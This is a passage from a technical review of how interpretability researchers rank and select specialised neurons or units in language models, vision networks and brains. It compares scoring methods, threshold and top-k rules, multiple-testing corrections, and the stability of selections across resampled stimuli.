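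Either number should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two sets that each contain a random 1 per cent of the neurons share 1 per cent of their members on average, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.005. For random sets of 30 per cent, the index is about 0.18. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), which compares sets of attention components before and after instruction tuning, tests each overlap against the hypergeometric distribution. This gives the exact probability that two random sets would share at least that many members.

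The same paper adds rank-biased overlap, which averages the overlap $o_d$ of the top $d$ items over every depth $d$:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\, o_d$$

With the paper's setting of $p = 0.9$, the first ten depths carry 65 per cent of the weight. That may suit a ranking of a few hundred attention heads, but for a selection of 1,310 neurons, nearly all of the list would get almost no weight.

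### A vote among six methods

Fan and colleagues made an early systematic comparison of ranking methods for language models. They ranked the 768 coordinates of a layer's output in three older models (BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R) for concepts such as parts of speech. Two of their six methods, Probeless (a mean difference) and intersection over union (IoU), work directly from the activations.

The other four methods train a classifier to recognise the concept. Three use linear classifiers, which give each neuron a weight, and score each neuron by the size of its weight. They differ in how they penalise large weights. Lasso pushes most weights to zero and keeps a few neurons, Ridge spreads the weight over groups of correlated neurons, and linguistic correlation analysis (LCA) combines the two penalties. The fourth, Gaussian, assumes that activations follow bell curves and adds neurons one at a time,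 each time choosing the one that most improves its classifier.

Nobody knows which neurons a method should select, so researchers usually test a selection by training a new classifier on it. Fan and colleagues argue that this favours methods that use a similar classifier. The test is also too easy. A classifier trained to identify parts of speech from BERT's neurons reached 98 per cent accuracy with the top 100 neurons from Ridge, and still reached 92 per cent with 100 random ones.

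They turned to voting instead, on the hypothesis that neurons chosen by several methods are more informative. One measure, AvgOverlap, is a method's average Jaccard index with the other methods. The other, NeuronVote, first builds a combined ranking in which a neuron earns more points the higher each method places it, and then compares each method's selection with the combined one. These are the averages for parts of speech in BERT, over the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons in three layers:

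| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| LCA | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Lasso | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Ridge | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| IoU | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Gaussian | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Random | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Only some pairs of ranking methods share over 60 per cent of their top neurons, although the paper's headline finding says this of ranking methods in general. Probeless and LCA overlapped by 66 per cent, and LCA and Lasso by up to 64 per cent. The overlap reached 55 per cent for Probeless and Lasso, but was at most 30 per cent for Probeless and IoU, and at most 29 per cent between Ridge and any other method. Gaussian shared few top neurons with any of them.

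Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a "lobby" of methods with nearly identical rankings could skew the vote in their own favour. LCA includes Lasso's penalty, so their agreement is partly built in. But Ridge did much worse even though it is also a linear classifier, and Probeless did best without training any classifier. They take this as evidence that the vote doesn't simply favour similar methods.

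But Probeless and Lasso are more closely related than they look. If the classes are balanced, as in this study, and the activations haven't been rescaled, a Lasso classifier with a penalty so strong that it can use only one neuron will select the one with the largest absolute mean difference, which Probeless also ranks first. With a weaker penalty the two rankings can diverge, but their agreement still isn't independent evidence, because both can favour neurons with large activations, such as A.

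A vote also penalises a method for detecting neurons that the others can't. A Gaussian classifier can in principle use differences in spread, so it could detect a neuron like D, which no ranking by mean difference would select. Its low score in the table may mean that it ranks neurons badly or that it selects a different kind of neuron.

### Judging a ranking apart from its classifier

A classifier's accuracy depends on both which neurons it receives and how well it uses them. Earlier studies often used the same classifier to rank neurons and to test the ranking, which mixes up these two factors. Antverg and Belinkov separated them by testing each ranking with two different classifiers.

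One study compared Probeless with two classifier-based rankings, Gaussian and Linear, across 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in multilingual BERT. Linear is a version of LCA. The study also tested each ranking in reverse order, which puts the supposedly least useful neurons first.

In about half of the combinations, the proper rankings beat a random order, which beat the reversed rankings, as expected. In the rest, one classifier could do better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking. A researcher who tested each ranking method only with its own classifier would have attributed the classifier's strength to the ranking.

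The Gaussian classifier's high accuracy came partly from memorisation. When the researchers gave words random labels, it learned them more easily than the linear classifier did, so its accuracy was weaker evidence that the neurons encode grammar. It also failed badly on some attributes, where few informative neurons had bell-shaped activations.

Comparing rankings within the same classifier gave different results. Even the linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own for small sets of neurons, though its own ranking was better for larger sets. Probeless usually did worse than both.

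The order changed again when Antverg and Belinkov tested whether the model uses the selected neurons. They shifted each neuron's activation from its average for one label towards its average for another, and counted how often the model's predicted word changed only in the intended attribute, for example from "makes" to "made". For Spanish gender in layer 2, this happened in 37 per cent of predictions with 50 Probeless neurons, 29 per cent with 50 Linear neurons and 25 per cent with 80 Gaussian neurons. Probeless did best in most of the multilingual BERT tests, but in XLM-R the Linear ranking did about as well.

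This test is also biased, because it shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference between the neuron's two averages, which is what Probeless ranks by. It wouldn't shift a neuron like D at all, even if the model relied on it. The result is good evidence against the Gaussian ranking's apparent superiority, but weaker evidence that a mean difference is the best way to find the neurons a model uses.

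### Four measures of face selectivity

Vision research has its own version of the disagreement. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared four measures on a VGG-16 network, a convolutional network trained here to recognise both faces and objects. They scored whole kernels and also individual units, meaning single positions in a kernel's map. Each measure came with its own rule for calling a unit face-selective:

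| Measure | Rule |
|---|---|
| Face selectivity index | Above 0.3, or a response to faces about twice as strong as to other images |
| d-prime, a difference in means relative to the spread | Above 0.65 |
| Wilcoxon test, which compares ranks instead of averages | Significant preference for faces, p < 0.001 |
| t-tests | Significant preference for faces over each of the other categories |

The face selectivity index marked up to 20 per cent of units as selective, and the other three measures marked at most 3 per cent. Part of this gap arises because a unit with a weak and erratic response can pass the index if its average is high enough relative to its response to other images, whereas the t-tests require a reliable preference over every category. For whole kernels, d-prime marked the most, up to 35 per cent.

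The t-test, Wilcoxon and d-prime rankings still resembled one another and differed from the index's when full rankings were compared, which removes the effect of the cutoffs. Their formulas would suggest this split, since all three account for how much the responses vary and the index doesn't. Their agreement is therefore closer to one piece of independent evidence than to three.

Lado and Dobs also ranked kernels in the last convolutional layer by the effect of removing them. The face selectivity index correlated most strongly with this ranking, but the absolute correlation was only 0.29. A measure that disagrees with three others may therefore be better at identifying the kernels the network uses, though none of the measures matched the ranking closely enough to replace removing kernels and measuring the effect.

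The researchers used each of the four measures to select 96 kernels from the last convolutional layer, then trained classifiers on them to distinguish the faces of 100 people. Accuracy was very similar for all four measures. Different sets of kernels may carry much the same information, but the test may also be too easy, as it was for Fan and colleagues. Each set contained almost a fifth of the layer's 512 kernels, and comparing the sets with 96 random kernels would help to tell these explanations apart.

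From the seventh convolutional layer onwards, the measures agreed better in a trained network than in an untrained one, and agreement rose with depth only in the trained network. This may be because training produces some units with a preference strong enough for any reasonable measure to detect.

### Contrast or consistency

Recordings of place cells suggest why scores disagree about weaker neurons. Zhang, Donoghue and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating place cell detection methods in Rats and Humans*, compared spatial information, which measures how much a cell's firing reveals about location, with analysis of variance (ANOVA), which extends the t-test to many locations. For both scores, they selected cells by comparison with shuffled data:

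| | Both scores | ANOVA only | Information only | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 69.4% | 14.1% | 4.6% | 61.8% |
| Humans | 12.1% | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.2% |

The last column, calculated from the others, gives the overlap expected if the two selections were unrelated. Agreement looks better in rats, but most of it would occur by chance because each score selects the large majority of cells. In humans, the overlap is more than five times the chance level.

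That agreement disappeared when Zhang and colleagues replaced the shuffle test for information with a fixed threshold of 0.25 bits per spike. Only 1 per cent of human cells then passed both tests, slightly below the 1.4 per cent expected by chance. The scores had not changed, so a low overlap can result from the cutoff as well as the formula.

In simulated cells, raising the background firing rate steadily lowered spatial information but had less effect on the ANOVA score. Making a cell skip some trials, or fire in a slightly different place each time, sharply lowered the ANOVA score but left spatial information almost unchanged. Spatial information therefore depends mainly on contrast, while the ANOVA score depends mainly on consistency. Similarly, the class selectivity index ranks C higher and the t-statistic ranks B higher.

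Simulations can also overstate how much methods agree. When Grijseels and colleagues applied their four place-cell methods to simulated cells with varied properties, every pair of methods selected more of the same cells than expected by chance, but in real recordings only one pair did. The simulation did not include cells that changed their preferred location partway through a session, as some real cells did.

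### Combining the rankings

If no single score is right, a researcher can average several rankings. The Borda count, a voting method, does this by giving each neuron points according to its place in each list. Averaging the five rankings in the table at the start puts A first with a mean rank of 2.2, just ahead of B with 2.3. Adding Cohen's d as a sixth score puts B first, with 2.08 against A's 2.17. But d and t rank the neurons identically on these data, so adding d only counts t's ranking twice.

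Zhou used a Borda count to select emotion neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The four scores were:

- Cohen's d between the emotion and neutral scenes
- the emotion's mean deviation from the average over all images, in standard deviations
- how often the neuron was among the most active 1 per cent of its layer, compared with other categories
- an entropy score based on the whole distribution of activations

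The selections barely overlapped, with Jaccard indices between 0.000 and 0.030. For sets of 256 neurons, the size Zhou chose for fear, an index of 0.030 would mean about 15 shared neurons. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since a single score can also select different neurons when the stimuli change.

Zhou's procedure took a ranked list of at least 2,048 neurons from each of four scores and converted each neuron's rank to a number from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). A neuron missing from a list received 1. A neuron's consensus score was its average over the four lists, and the procedure selected the neurons with the lowest scores. A neuron halfway down all four lists would score 0.5, ranking ahead of a neuron that came first on one list and was missing from the other three, which would score 0.75.

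A Borda count can produce a combined selection even when the scores agree on no neurons. If Zhou's four lists had no neurons in common, the 256 selected neurons would be the top 64 from each list. Readers need to see how many lists each selected neuron appeared on to know how much the scores agree.

Giving every score an equal vote also assumes that each one is worth including. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) tested four related scores separately in three models that process speech. All four scores were based on the share of tokens on which a neuron's activation was positive. For each emotion, the researchers switched off the highest-ranked 0.5 per cent of neurons.

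With either of two scores, switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy on the intended emotion by about 12 to 15 percentage points and changed accuracy on the others by less than 2 points on average. One of these scores measures how far an emotion's share lies from the average over all emotions, and the other measures the gap between the top two emotions. Ranking by the share alone, or by its entropy, mostly failed to find emotion-specific neurons. In Audio Flamingo 3, switching off the neurons with the highest shares lowered accuracy by about 35 points on every emotion, as one might expect if many of them, like E, serve all categories. Zhou's frequency score subtracts the other categories, so it may avoid this weakness. Averaging all four rankings could have diluted the two useful ones.

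Combining rankings should help most when the methods make different mistakes. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, chose relevance propagation and integrated gradients for this reason, although in their tests the attribution methods, including the combination, agreed with one another at an average Jaccard index of 0.63 to 0.68. They ranked rows of weight matrices in Llama-3.1-8B by general importance and removed the lowest 30 per cent. A good ranking should leave the model's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error, as low as possible:

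| Ranking | Perplexity after removal |
|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 830 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 |
| Borda count of both | 66 |
| Borda count with the integrated-gradients ranks shuffled | 119 |

Combining relevance propagation with integrated gradients worked better than using either alone. But shuffling the integrated gradients ranking still gave a far better result than relevance propagation alone, so much of that improvement didn't depend on which rows integrated gradients had ranked highly. The drop from 98 to 66 is a fairer measure of what the combination adds.

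Combining rankings can't remove an error they all share. If every score in a Borda count is based on a difference in averages, D will stay near the bottom however many scores the researcher combines.

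## How does the choice of threshold or top-k change the selection?

A threshold selects every neuron that scores above it, so the number selected depends on the model and the stimuli. A top-k rule always selects k neurons, even in a model with no specialised ones, where a strict threshold would usually select none.

### The rules and what they assume

| Rule | What it selects | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
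| Fixed score threshold | Every neuron above a chosen score, such as a Cohen's d of 0.5 | A given score means the same thing in every layer and model |
| Significance, uncorrected | Every neuron with a p-value below 0.05 | False positives from 5 per cent of the unselective neurons do no harm |
| Significance, corrected | Every neuron that passes a stricter limit, set by the number of tests | Very small p-values are accurate |
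| Threshold from shuffled labels | Every neuron that scores higher than shuffled labels would normally allow | If the category had no effect, any stimulus could equally well carry either label |
| Top-k over the whole model | The k highest-ranked neurons | About k neurons are specialised, and scores are comparable between layers |
| Top-k per layer | The k highest-ranked neurons in each layer | Every layer has about the same number of specialised neurons |

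*Language Arithmetics* (2025) combines an activity threshold with a top-k rule, as Tang and colleagues did, and keeps the 1 to 5 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy. *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) uses top-k alongside a rule called top-p, which adds neurons from the top of the list until they account for a set share of all activity. Applied to the mean differences in the five-neuron table (4 for A, 1 for B and 0.2 for C), a top-p rule would select A alone at 75 per cent, and A and B at 90 per cent. Top-p selects fewer neurons when the scores are concentrated in a few of them, but the researcher still has to choose p.

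### Testing 76,800 units at once

GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 48 layers with 1,600 residual-stream coordinates each, or 76,800 units. Selecting the top 1 per cent always gives 768 units, even if no unit distinguishes the target category from the controls. In that case, t values would still vary by chance. If the units varied independently, the top 768 would have t values from about 2.3 to a little over 4, so the ranking would look much like one with truly selective units at the top.

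A significance test gives each unit a p-value, the probability of a score at least that high if the unit doesn't distinguish the categories. With a threshold of 0.05, about 5 per cent of unselective units pass by chance. In GPT2-XL that would be about 3,840 units if none were selective, five times as many as selecting the top 1 per cent would give.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts a well-known example of this problem from brain research. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis without correction found voxels that seemed to respond, but no clusters of voxels remained after correction. *Go Figure* (2025) points out that the published image showed only the uncorrected result, which many readers remember.

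*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports the same effect in BERT with all its weights replaced by random numbers. The network had learned nothing, but some of its activity patterns still correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative, at p < 0.05. According to the paper, correction should remove these weak correlations.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the p-value limit by the number of tests. For GPT2-XL, 0.05/76,800 is about 0.00000065, so a unit needs a t of about 4.8 instead of 1.6. This keeps the chance of any false positive at 5 per cent or less, though it can miss many units with real but modest differences.

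False discovery rate control instead limits the expected share of false positives among the selected units. In the usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

where $m$ is the number of tests and $q$ is the acceptable share of false positives. She then selects the first $i$ units. Suppose 768 units in GPT2-XL have p-values of 0.0005 or less. Chance alone would produce about 38 such units, since 0.0005 × 76,800 = 38.4. That is 5 per cent of 768, so with $q$ = 0.05 she can keep them all.

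This correction removes few significant results when many of the effects are real. Lin and colleagues ran 72 tests of whether shifting the activations of their selected neurons pushed a model towards a particular answer. Of these, 43 were significant before correction and 42 after it. The one that dropped out had a p-value of 0.035, above the limit for rank 43 of 43/72 × 0.05, or about 0.030.

Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary when units are strongly correlated, as residual-stream coordinates often are. Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so a coordinate often has similar values after neighbouring layers, and the 76,800 tests partly overlap.

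Shuffling the category labels can give a threshold that accounts for the number of units tested. The researcher shuffles the labels, recomputes every unit's score and records the highest. After, say, 1,000 shuffles, she sets the threshold at the value that only 5 per cent of these highest scores exceed. Each shuffle preserves the correlations between units, so testing many correlated units doesn't make the threshold needlessly strict.

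Comparing each unit only with its own shuffled scores, as Grijseels and colleagues did for place cells, gives one p-value per unit, and these p-values still need correcting for the number of units tested. With few stimuli, it may be impossible for any unit to pass the corrected threshold. For example, AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units involved in understanding other minds using a localiser with 10 stories per category. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 stories into two groups of 10, so the smallest possible p-value from shuffling is about 0.0000054. That is above the Bonferroni limit for GPT2-XL, so no unit could pass, however selective it was. At least one more pair of stories per category would be needed, since a unit could pass with 12.

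Passing any of these tests shows only that a unit's activation differs between the two sets of stimuli, which can happen even in an untrained network. For example, sentences and strings of non-words contain different tokens, so some units with random weights will respond differently to them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. Some effects are large compared with chance but no larger than those in the random copy.

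### More stimuli, more significant units

Because t grows with the number of stimuli, a unit with a d of 0.2 has an expected t of 1.0 with 50 stimuli per category and 4.5 with 1,000. The unit is no more selective in the second case, but the researcher has much better evidence that the difference isn't zero.

An invented case shows the effect on the size of the selection. Suppose 10,000 of GPT2-XL's units have a d of 0.2 and the other 66,800 don't distinguish the categories at all. Counting only units that respond more to the targets, each rule would select roughly this many on average:

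| Stimuli per category | Expected t at d = 0.2 | p < 0.05, uncorrected | False discovery rate of 5% | Bonferroni | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 5,900 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 | 768 |
| 240 | 2.2 | 10,400 | 2,300 | 40 | 768 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 13,300 | 10,200 | 3,500 | 768 |

All three significance rules select more units as the data grow. With 1,000 stimuli, false discovery rate control finds nearly all of the 10,000 units that differ. Calling them specialised would be misleading, because at a d of 0.2 a unit's activations on the two categories overlap by about 92 per cent if they are normally distributed.

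The top 1 per cent contains 768 units however many stimuli are used, but using more stimuli reduces the number selected by chance. With 50 stimuli, about a third of the 768 would have no real difference between categories, compared with only about 10 units with 240 stimuli.

A fixed threshold on d has the opposite problem from a significance test, because it produces more false positives with few stimuli. If none of GPT2-XL's 76,800 units were selective, more than 10,000 would still exceed a d of 0.5 by chance with 10 stimuli per category, but almost certainly none would with 240. A researcher can guard against both problems by requiring a significant difference and a minimum d.

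Brain scans also show that a region can respond significantly to a task without being specialised for it. *Whole-brain, gray and white matter time-locked functional signal changes with simple tasks* reports significant signal changes in nearly all brain regions during simple tasks, including regions that researchers don't expect to be involved. The regions traditionally associated with each task still responded most strongly, so ranking regions by response strength would have found them.

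The number of voxels that reach a fixed significance threshold varies a lot from person to person, so localiser studies often take the top 10 per cent instead. *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* supports this practice. In data held back from the selection, the top 10 per cent showed the strongest selectivity, and selectivity fell as less significant voxels were added. A fixed size also makes people or models easier to compare. *Neural Patterns Reveal Lateral Occipital Complex Representation of Ensemble Mean Orientation* first defined brain regions by corrected significance, which gave regions of different sizes. It then defined a second set from the 100 most responsive voxels, because the size of a region can affect how much information an analysis finds in it.

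AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units by top-k. To show where language selectivity lay in each model, they instead counted the units that passed a threshold of p < 0.05 after false discovery rate correction, giving slightly more weight to units with smaller p-values.

### One ranking or one per layer

A top-k over the whole model can take most of its neurons from a few layers, possibly because the specialised neurons are concentrated there. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) ranked neurons from all 28 layers together and found that those responding most consistently to particular people or other entities were mostly in layers 0 to 5.

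Selecting the top k neurons in each layer would hide differences in how many language neurons the layers contain. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* used the entropy score LAPE and found 2 language neurons in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B and 90 in layer 3. Taking the top 50 from each layer would have added 48 weaker candidates from layer 1 and excluded 40 of the neurons found in layer 3.

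But a cluster can also come from the scoring. A mean difference favours layers with large activations. The t-statistic removes that advantage but doesn't prevent the same residual-stream coordinate from being selected at many layers. This happens when a coordinate is selective after one layer and later layers barely change it. In the extreme case, GPT2-XL's top 768 units could be 16 coordinates, each selected after all 48 layers.

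Researchers can limit this clustering without giving every layer the same quota. *Neural FOXP2* puts features from all the candidate layers into a single ranking, with an optional cap on how many can come from one layer. Researchers can also leave the selection alone and draw the random comparison set from the same layers. Lin and colleagues found sets of emotion neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni, and between 48 and 73 per cent of each set lay in the last quarter of the layers. When they compared these sets with random neurons matched layer by layer, the selected neurons were still better at pushing the model towards the intended emotion, by almost the same margin as without the matching, so their position in the network doesn't explain their effect.

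### What happens as the selection grows

Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured how the size of the selection affects an ablation test. They studied seven language models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters and 67 syntactic phenomena, such as agreement between subject and verb. Each phenomenon had 1,000 sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. For each phenomenon, they ranked residual-stream units by t on 500 pairs, set the top units to zero and tested the model on the other 500. The model counted as correct on a pair if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

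These are the average losses of accuracy, in percentage points, with the number of units for GPT2-XL as an example:

| Share switched off | Units in GPT2-XL | Top-ranked units | Random units | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 384 | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 | 5.5 |
| 1% | 768 | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 3,840 | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 | 1.2 |

The top 5 per cent of units did the most damage, but random units did nearly as much. The best size depends on how the damage from selected and random units is compared, since the ratio is highest at 0.5 per cent and the difference is largest at 1 per cent.

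Going from 1 to 5 per cent added 7.6 points of damage for top-ranked units and 11.0 for random ones. The additional top-ranked units may therefore be no more important for syntax than random units. But the damage doesn't simply add up, because a model that has already lost much of its accuracy has less to lose.

The models also differed widely around these averages. At 1 per cent, the loss was 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral, but only 0.76 in DeepSeek. Kryvosheieva and colleagues add that any top-k selection may miss syntactic information spread across many weakly selective units.

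Zhao and colleagues found a similar trade-off for emotion neurons in models that process speech. They varied the share of neurons they switched off while keeping the model and the score the same. Switching off a small share mainly reduced accuracy on the intended emotion. Larger shares reduced it further, but also reduced accuracy on the other emotions. They chose 0.5 per cent as a compromise and used it for all three of their models.

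A larger selection can also look more consistent. Duncan, Pattamadilok and colleagues (2009), in *Consistency and variability in functional localisers*, compared brain regions from two localiser scans in 45 people. The regions overlapped most when the threshold was minimally selective. Larger sets share more members by chance, which explains some of the increase in overlap.

### How researchers choose k

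Many researchers fix k in advance. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 per cent of units, and Shilov and colleagues took five neurons per layer for each prompt. Fixing k prevents researchers from choosing the size that gives the best result, but the same percentage can have very different effects in different models. Switching off the top 0.125 per cent of language units lowered Gemma-2B's average score on three language benchmarks from 69.7 to 45.4. In LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same share lowered the score only from 77.1 to 75.4, while switching off 1 per cent lowered it to 55.9. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that the top 1 per cent selected by their reasoning and social localisers might not match the number of units specialised for those abilities.

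Others tune k, and the value they choose depends on what they tune it for. Lin and colleagues wanted neurons that respond to the same concept in audio and in text, so they used 20 per cent of their data to find the k that gave the highest Jaccard index between the audio and text selections. This was 100 or 200 for all 12 combinations of model and task. They then selected the neurons again on the remaining data before measuring the overlap, so the reported overlap didn't come from the data used to tune k.

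Lin and colleagues chose k to get the closest match between audio and text, and the best value for emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni was 100. Zhao and colleagues chose it to get a clear effect on behaviour, and their 0.5 per cent amounts to about 2,650 neurons per emotion in the same model, over 26 times as many. When Lin and colleagues also tested behaviour, they had to switch off 1,618 neurons, pooled over five emotions, before accuracy on emotions fell by more than 10 per cent and stayed down.

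*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) chose k by comparing the selected neurons with random ones. The researchers ranked neurons in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by size of activation and switched off the top k, with k between 5 and 100. With 10 neurons switched off, the model's agreement with human judgements of toxicity and sentiment fell significantly, while its accuracy on unrelated science questions barely changed. From 30 neurons upwards, even random selections substantially reduced accuracy on the science questions, so the researchers settled on 10. They interpret the damage at 30 as a sign that k exceeded the number of task-specific neurons. However, the damage from switching off random neurons shows how many neurons the model can lose, which may have little to do with how many are specialised.

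A researcher who chooses k to give the clearest difference between selected and random neurons will overestimate that difference unless they measure it again on new data. Using separate data isn't always practical. Lin and colleagues had as few as 8 validation examples for some labels, so they used test data to choose the number of neurons for their steering experiment, in which they shifted activations. They reduced the risk of bias by basing that choice on a different experiment, in which they switched neurons off.

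Repeating the analysis with other values of k shows whether a conclusion depends on the value chosen. In *Functionally analogous body- and animacy-responsive areas are present in the dog*, which compares dog and human brains, the researchers chose a cutoff of the top 10 per cent of voxels before measuring any responses. They later repeated the main analysis with cutoffs from 1 to 100 per cent, in steps of 5.

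## How stable is the selection when the stimuli change?

The selection can change a lot with new stimuli, even when most neurons keep similar scores. Researchers measure stability by repeating the selection on different stimuli and comparing the results. In language models, the share of selected neurons that recurs has ranged from zero to 95 per cent, depending on the scoring method, the number of stimuli and how much the new stimuli differ from the old ones.

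In the table of five neurons, A ranks first by mean difference over all eight prompts. On the odd-numbered prompts, A averages 8 for operations and 10 for entities, so its difference is −2 and B ranks first. On the even-numbered prompts, A's difference is 10 and it ranks first again. There are 18 ways to divide the prompts into two halves with two operations and two entities each. A ranks first in both halves in 12 of them, and B ranks first in one half in the other six. A single split would therefore suggest either perfect agreement or none, so averaging over many splits is better.

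### Split halves, bootstrap samples and new corpora

In a split-half test, the researcher divides the stimuli into two halves, selects neurons with each half and measures how much the two selections overlap. The halves have no stimuli in common, so a quirk of one half can't produce agreement. But each selection uses only half the stimuli, so the test underestimates the stability of a selection made from all of them.

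The bootstrap keeps the sample at its full size by drawing stimuli with replacement. Some stimuli then appear several times, and about 37 per cent don't appear at all. Any two bootstrap samples share about 40 per cent of the original stimuli. They also reflect the same chance features of the original sample, so their rankings agree more than rankings from separate sets of stimuli would.

For scores that behave like averages, the size of this effect is easy to calculate. If scores from two halves correlate at $r$ across neurons, scores from two bootstrap samples correlate at about

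$$\frac{1 + r}{2}$$

The next table shows what this does to the top 1 per cent if the scores are jointly normal:

| Correlation between halves | Top 1% that recurs in the other half | Correlation between bootstrap samples | Top 1% that recurs in another bootstrap sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.50 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 0.90 | 54% |
| 0.9 | 54% | 0.95 | 67% |

In the first row, no neuron is selective. The split-half test gives an overlap of 1 per cent, as it should, but the bootstrap gives 13 per cent. A bootstrap result therefore needs its own chance level, which the researcher can get by shuffling the category labels once and then bootstrapping the shuffled data.

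A test on a new corpus is more demanding, because the new sentences may also differ in vocabulary, length and style. Low overlap between the two selections is also harder to interpret, because the corpora may activate different neurons or one corpus may be too small to give a reliable ranking. Split-half tests within each corpus help to separate these explanations.

Some papers report overlap and others the Jaccard index. For two sets of equal size with an overlap of $o$, the conversion is

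$$J = \frac{o}{2 - o}$$

An overlap of 80 per cent is thus a Jaccard index of 0.67.

### Why the top of a list is fragile

Even when normally distributed scores from two halves of the stimuli correlate at 0.9, only about 54 per cent of the neurons in the top 1 per cent for one half are also in the top 1 per cent for the other. The cutoff for the top 1 per cent is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. A neuron exactly at the cutoff in one half scores 0.9 × 2.33 = 2.09 on average in the other, so it has only a 30 per cent chance of being selected again. A neuron at 3 standard deviations has an 80 per cent chance, but few neurons score that high, and 38 per cent of those selected lie between 2.33 and 2.5.

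The recurring share would rise to 85 per cent if the correlation were 0.99. It would be 69 per cent if the correlation stayed at 0.9 but the selection covered the top 10 per cent, although chance alone would then give 10 per cent.

Stability also depends on the shape of the score distribution. If 768 of GPT2-XL's units had an expected t of 10 and the rest had an expected t of 0, practically all 768 would recur in the top 1 per cent with new stimuli. A heavy tail like this makes the selection stable because few neurons lie near the cutoff.

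Near-ties have the opposite effect, and can make a selection change almost completely with new stimuli even when it contains almost no false positives. In the earlier invented case, 10,000 of GPT2-XL's 76,800 units have a d of 0.2 and the others don't distinguish the categories. With 1,000 stimuli per category, almost all of the top 768 units would come from those 10,000. But the 10,000 are equally selective, so which of them reached the top would depend on chance. Two separate sets of stimuli would share only about 8 per cent of their top 768 units, even though the t values of all 76,800 units would correlate at about 0.7.

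Cancer researchers met this problem when they ranked genes by how well their activity predicted the course of the disease. Two published lists for breast cancer, with 456 and 231 genes, had only 17 in common. In *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005) tested whether lists would differ even when the data source and method were the same. From 96 patients with measurements for 5,852 genes, they repeatedly drew 77 patients and each time picked the 70 genes that correlated most strongly with survival.

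Any two of these groups shared at least 58 patients, but their 70-gene lists had an average of only 33.7 genes in common. With bootstrap samples, which shared fewer patients, the average fell to 12.2. The top genes had correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 with survival, and the typical error in a correlation was about 0.1. Many other genes had correlations nearly as high, so a gene ranked around 1,000th in one group could reach the top 70 in another.

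Seven other sets of 70 genes, some from as far down as ranks 701 to 770, predicted survival about as well as the top 70. Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany calculated in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list* (2006) that breast cancer studies would need several thousand patients for two lists to share half their genes. Researchers who study language models have an advantage because they can often generate thousands of stimuli with little effort.

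### Two results on one scale

Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran a split-half test on the units that distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. With 500 sentence pairs in each half, the top 1 per cent of units by t-value overlapped by 63 to 95 per cent (averaged over seven models), depending on the grammatical phenomenon. In the control with mislabelled sentences, which used 250 pairs per half, the overlap was 1.03 per cent, about chance.

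Kryvosheieva and colleagues also divided the pairs into five sets of 200 and found slightly lower overlaps. The smaller samples would be enough to explain the drop. The comparison may also have been stricter, because they recorded the intersection of the sets of selected units, and a unit is less likely to appear in all five sets than in both of two.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, used the bootstrap to re-examine neurons that supposedly signal when a language model is making up an answer. They asked Gemma 3 4B each question ten times and kept the questions that it got right every time or wrong every time. They used the contributions of 348,160 MLP neurons to train a classifier, with the same kind of penalty as Lasso, to tell the two groups apart. They selected the few neurons with non-zero weights.

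They repeated this on five bootstrap samples for each of three question sets. The average Jaccard index between selections was 0.47 for general trivia, 0.69 for biomedical questions and 0.45 for questions from web searches. Converting both studies' results gives:

| | Syntax units | Hallucination neurons |
|---|---|---|
| How neurons qualify | Top 1% by t | Non-zero weight in a sparse classifier |
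| What the researchers compared | Two separate halves | Five bootstrap samples |
| Overlap | 63–95% | 62–82% |
| Jaccard index | 0.46–0.91 | 0.45–0.69 |
| Overlap of random sets | 1% | under 0.01% |

The conversion is only approximate for the hallucination neurons, because the number selected can vary between bootstrap samples. The two studies look equally stable at the lower end, but bootstrap samples share stimuli, whereas halves don't. The hallucination neurons would probably overlap less than the table shows if they were selected using separate stimuli.

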